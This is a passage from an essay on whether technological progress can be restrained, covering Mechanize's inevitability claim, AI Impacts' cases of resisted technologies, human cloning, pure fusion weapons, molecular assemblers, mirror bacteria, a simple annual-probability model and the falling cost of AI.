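In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make the much stronger claim that people will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever anyone chooses, and that bans and subsidies change only the timing. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. Besides simultaneous discovery, they point to the Aztecs and the Spanish, who both had irrigation, street grids, currency and bureaucracies after more than 10,000 years apart. They also say that enough computing power to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, became available only around 2020, and that OpenAI trained it two years later.

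They acknowledge that some countries have largely given up nuclear power, but reply that coal and gas do the same job. They say the real test is a technology with no substitute, such as nuclear weapons. They argue that when a technology offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages", attempts to prevent it will fail. They concede that human cloning "appears to be a genuine counterexample", but they think it is weak evidence because a country that cloned people would wait decades for any benefit.

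In *Technocalvinism*, Drago answers that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but didn't use them for transport. Some historians blame the lack of draught animals, but people could have pushed carts or wheelbarrows. Drago also cites solar and wind power, which governments subsidised for years before either could compete with coal. This is good evidence against "roughly the same order", since solar and wind would have become cheap later without the subsidies, but it is weaker evidence that people can do without a technology permanently.

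His best objection is that Mechanize's claim can't be proven wrong, because Mechanize judges whether a technology offered a decisive advantage by whether people developed it. Barnett and colleagues could fix this by listing in advance the technologies they think nobody can resist, but they name only one, AI that replaces human workers. Kulveit, in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, adds that they treat humanity's ability to coordinate as fixed, when it could improve.

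Even if Barnett and colleagues are right, restrictions can still help, because they accept that restrictions can delay a technology. If a dangerous technology arrives 30 years late, people have 30 more years to prepare a defence.

### Resisted temptations

The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, from the research group AI Impacts, collects cases where people could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms to others. AI Impacts researcher Jeffrey Heninger studied three cases in detail, and the group's *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from them.

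The first is geoengineering, here meaning the release of particles high in the atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the Earth. AI Impacts puts the possible benefit at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and the cost at about a thousandth of that. Climate scientists and campaigners have blocked most experiments, partly by arguing that nobody has shown them to be safe, though that is hard to show without experiments. This restraint depended on a small community, and after the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold within two years. In 2025 ARIA, a British government research agency, announced funding for small outdoor experiments.

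With nuclear power, restraint also made the technology more expensive. Builders normally learn to make a technology more cheaply as they build more of it, and reactor builders were doing so until about 1970. Then public opposition and new safety rules cut the number of new plants, so builders had fewer chances to learn. AI Impacts says that American rules raised construction costs tenfold. Neglect helped to keep reactors expensive, whereas Bostrom expects general progress to make neglected technologies easier.

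The third case is human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. These trials might have made COVID-19 vaccines available more than a month sooner, but the first one for COVID-19 came only after regulators had approved several vaccines in the usual way. People blame the ethics boards that review trials when an approved trial goes wrong, but rarely when a good trial doesn't happen.

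AI Impacts acknowledges that the main weakness of these cases is that the benefits to the world were enormous, but it isn't clear that anyone could have collected them. A vaccine maker that sold every dose it could produce would have gained little from saving more lives. People may find it much easier to pass up a trillion dollars when most of it would go to strangers.

### Human cloning

Dolly the sheep, born in 1996, was the first mammal cloned from an adult cell and the only lamb produced from 277 reconstructed eggs. Chinese scientists announced the first monkeys cloned by the same general method in 2018. They had put 79 embryos into 21 surrogate mothers and got two healthy babies. Nobody has credibly reported a cloned human baby. A company linked to a religious sect claimed one in 2002 but never produced evidence.

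Dozens of countries ban human reproductive cloning, and scientists who tried it would probably lose their careers. The low success rate is also a barrier, because few doctors would accept the many failed pregnancies that would result. Demand is weak too, because most people who want children can have them in other ways, and a clone of a dead child would be a different person with the same genes.

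Gene editing suggests that restraint does less when a technique is easier, because fewer people are needed to use it. Most scientists also opposed editing embryos to make babies, and nearly everyone in the field held back. But in 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui, who worked with a small team, announced that he had done it and that twin girls had been born. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

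### Pure fusion weapons

Every known hydrogen bomb uses a fission bomb to set off the fusion. A pure fusion weapon wouldn't need a fission bomb, or the scarce plutonium or highly enriched uranium that goes into one. It would bring the world somewhat closer to Bostrom's "easy nukes".

The US Department of Energy has declassified very little about its attempt to develop such a weapon. It has disclosed that it made "a substantial investment", that no credible design resulted, and that the United States neither has such a weapon nor is developing one. In 1997 Bethe urged President Clinton not to fund work on new kinds of nuclear weapon, including this one, but the effort had already failed by then.

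Difficulty is therefore the main explanation for the absence of pure fusion weapons. In 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California, which fills a building the size of three football fields, became the first laboratory to get more energy out of a fusion reaction than its lasers had put in. The reaction released about as much energy as three-quarters of a kilogram of TNT. States that already have hydrogen bombs also have little need for another kind. This doesn't prove that a pure fusion weapon is impossible, and outsiders can't easily judge why a secret programme failed. But a rich government with expert staff and a strong motive tried to build one and did not succeed.

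### Drexler's assemblers

In *Engines of Creation* (1986) the engineer Eric Drexler imagined assemblers, machines the size of large molecules that would build things by placing reactive molecules in exact positions. Some could copy themselves, and he warned that runaway copies might consume the living world, a scenario later called "grey goo".

The chemist Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a form of carbon, argued in 2001 that assemblers were impossible for two reasons. To control a reaction, a machine would have to hold every atom nearby, and there isn't room for that many "fingers". The fingers would also stick to the atoms they were holding. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that ribosomes, the parts of living cells that make proteins, already assemble molecules without them. In an exchange published in *Chemical & Engineering News*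 in 2003, Smalley answered that ribosomes and enzymes work in water and can't make things like steel or silicon crystals. Drexler said his machines would instead move molecules into place mechanically in a dry environment.

Smalley's two objections don't refute that design. Ribosomes show that one kind of molecular assembly is possible, much as the brain shows that one level of intelligence is possible, but they don't prove that the design would work. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council judged that nobody could yet reliably predict what such systems would achieve, and called for experiments.

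AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists nanotechnology as a possible case of resisted temptation, though the group hasn't investigated it. Restraint is probably not the main reason molecular assemblers haven't been built. Nobody has shown a practical way to build one, so there has been little temptation to resist. An assembler would also need many years of work before it made anything useful, and most government money for nanotechnology went to new materials and chemistry, which gave useful results sooner.

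### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules of life can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right glove. Living things nearly always use the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of the opposite forms, and nobody has made one.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should make a mirror bacterium, one built from mirror images of the molecules found in natural bacteria. Immune systems recognise many germs by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it, and the viruses and other organisms that normally limit bacterial populations might not be able to attack it. In the worst case it could spread widely and kill people, animals and plants. The scientists thought making one was probably at least ten years away, and some of them had previously wanted to work towards it. They recommended that funders not support such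 work unless strong evidence emerged that it was safe.

Scientists and ethicists discussed the question at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and that year UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. In January 2026 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* set its Doomsday Clock, a symbol of how close the world is to catastrophe, nearer to midnight than ever before, and cited mirror life as one of the dangers. Researchers still disagree about how early in the work toward mirror life they should stop, because mirror molecules on their own can't reproduce and some could be used to make longer-lasting medicines.

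The warning about mirror bacteria is close to what Ćirković hoped for when he proposed mapping dangerous inventions in advance. Conditions also favour restraint, since few groups have the skills and a whole mirror bacterium has no obvious use that separate molecules couldn't serve. But so far nobody has built one almost entirely because it is difficult. Whether people will hold back will become clear only when making one is easy, and anyone who wants to cause a catastrophe can now learn from the warning where to look.

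| Technology | Main reason people haven't built or used it widely | Other reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | Restraint | Benefits mostly go to others |
| Nuclear power | Restraint in some countries | High cost, and other fuels do the same job |
| Vaccine challenge trials | Restraint | Little profit for vaccine makers |
| Human cloning | Restraint | Low success rate, weak demand |
| Pure fusion weapons | Difficulty | Other hydrogen bombs already work |
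| Molecular assemblers | Difficulty | Cost, with no early payoff |
| Mirror bacteria | Difficulty | Weak demand, and restraint since 2024 |

None of the four cases of restraint involved giving up a quick military advantage, so they don't refute the narrower version of Mechanize's claim. Biological weapons are a better test, and the result is discouraging because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning them and then ran a huge secret programme. The United States, however, had ended its own programme in 1969, partly because it already had nuclear weapons and didn't want to show poorer countries a cheap alternative to them.

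### A small chance every year

Restraint seldom brings the chance of an attempt down to zero, as He Jiankui showed. But it doesn't have to. Suppose a dangerous technology has a 2 percent chance of appearing each year. The chance that it appears within a century is

1 − 0.98^100 = 87 percent

If restraint cuts the yearly chance to 0.1 percent, the figure becomes

1 − 0.999^100 = about 10 percent

The same technology goes from likely to unlikely within a human lifetime or so, though it is just as possible as before. People who say it will come "eventually" may still be right, because at 0.1 percent a year the chance within a thousand years is 63 percent. But a century's delay would give people time to develop a vaccine, a detector or a better treaty.

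The yearly chance depends partly on how many groups are able to make the attempt. If each group independently has a 0.1 percent chance of going ahead in a given year, the total chance is 0.1 percent with one group, about 2 percent with 20, and about 63 percent with a thousand. So if a technology gets cheaper and more groups can afford it, the yearly chance rises unless each group becomes more careful.

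If the yearly chance of the event starts at 0.1 percent and doubles every decade, the chance that it has happened is 27 percent after 50 years and 73 percent after 70, and it is practically certain to have happened after 100. If the yearly chance stayed at 0.1 percent, the chance that it had happened after 100 years would be about 10 percent.

### Falling costs

The cost of AI is falling much faster than that. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop. The rate varies a lot between tasks. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics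 test but only 3.23-fold on another.

If the cost of AI work falls 13-fold a year, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $450,000 in three years and less than $3,000 in five. Only a government or a very large company could pay for it today, but millions of people could in five years. Developers can refuse to let customers use a model for harm, but this protection may not last long, because someone who runs a model at home can remove its safeguards. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a home computer's graphics chip are a year or less behind the best models.

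Epoch AI's estimate covers the cost of repeating what AI systems can already do, but reaching a new level first is getting more expensive. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Restraint is therefore easiest before anyone has built a dangerous system, when only a handful of companies could afford to build one. Even then, as AI Impacts points out, AI development is harder to monitor than nuclear power. A reactor under construction is easy to see, but a data centre training a powerful AI may look much like one updating a search engine.

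Cheaper AI also doesn't make everything else cheaper. If a project needs $1 million of AI work and $1 million of laboratory work, free AI would only halve the cost. The yearly chance could then level off instead of doubling every decade, unless AI systems also made the laboratory work much easier. Nearly the whole cost of a software-only attack can fall, but the defenders' costs fall too. If they try, defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws first.
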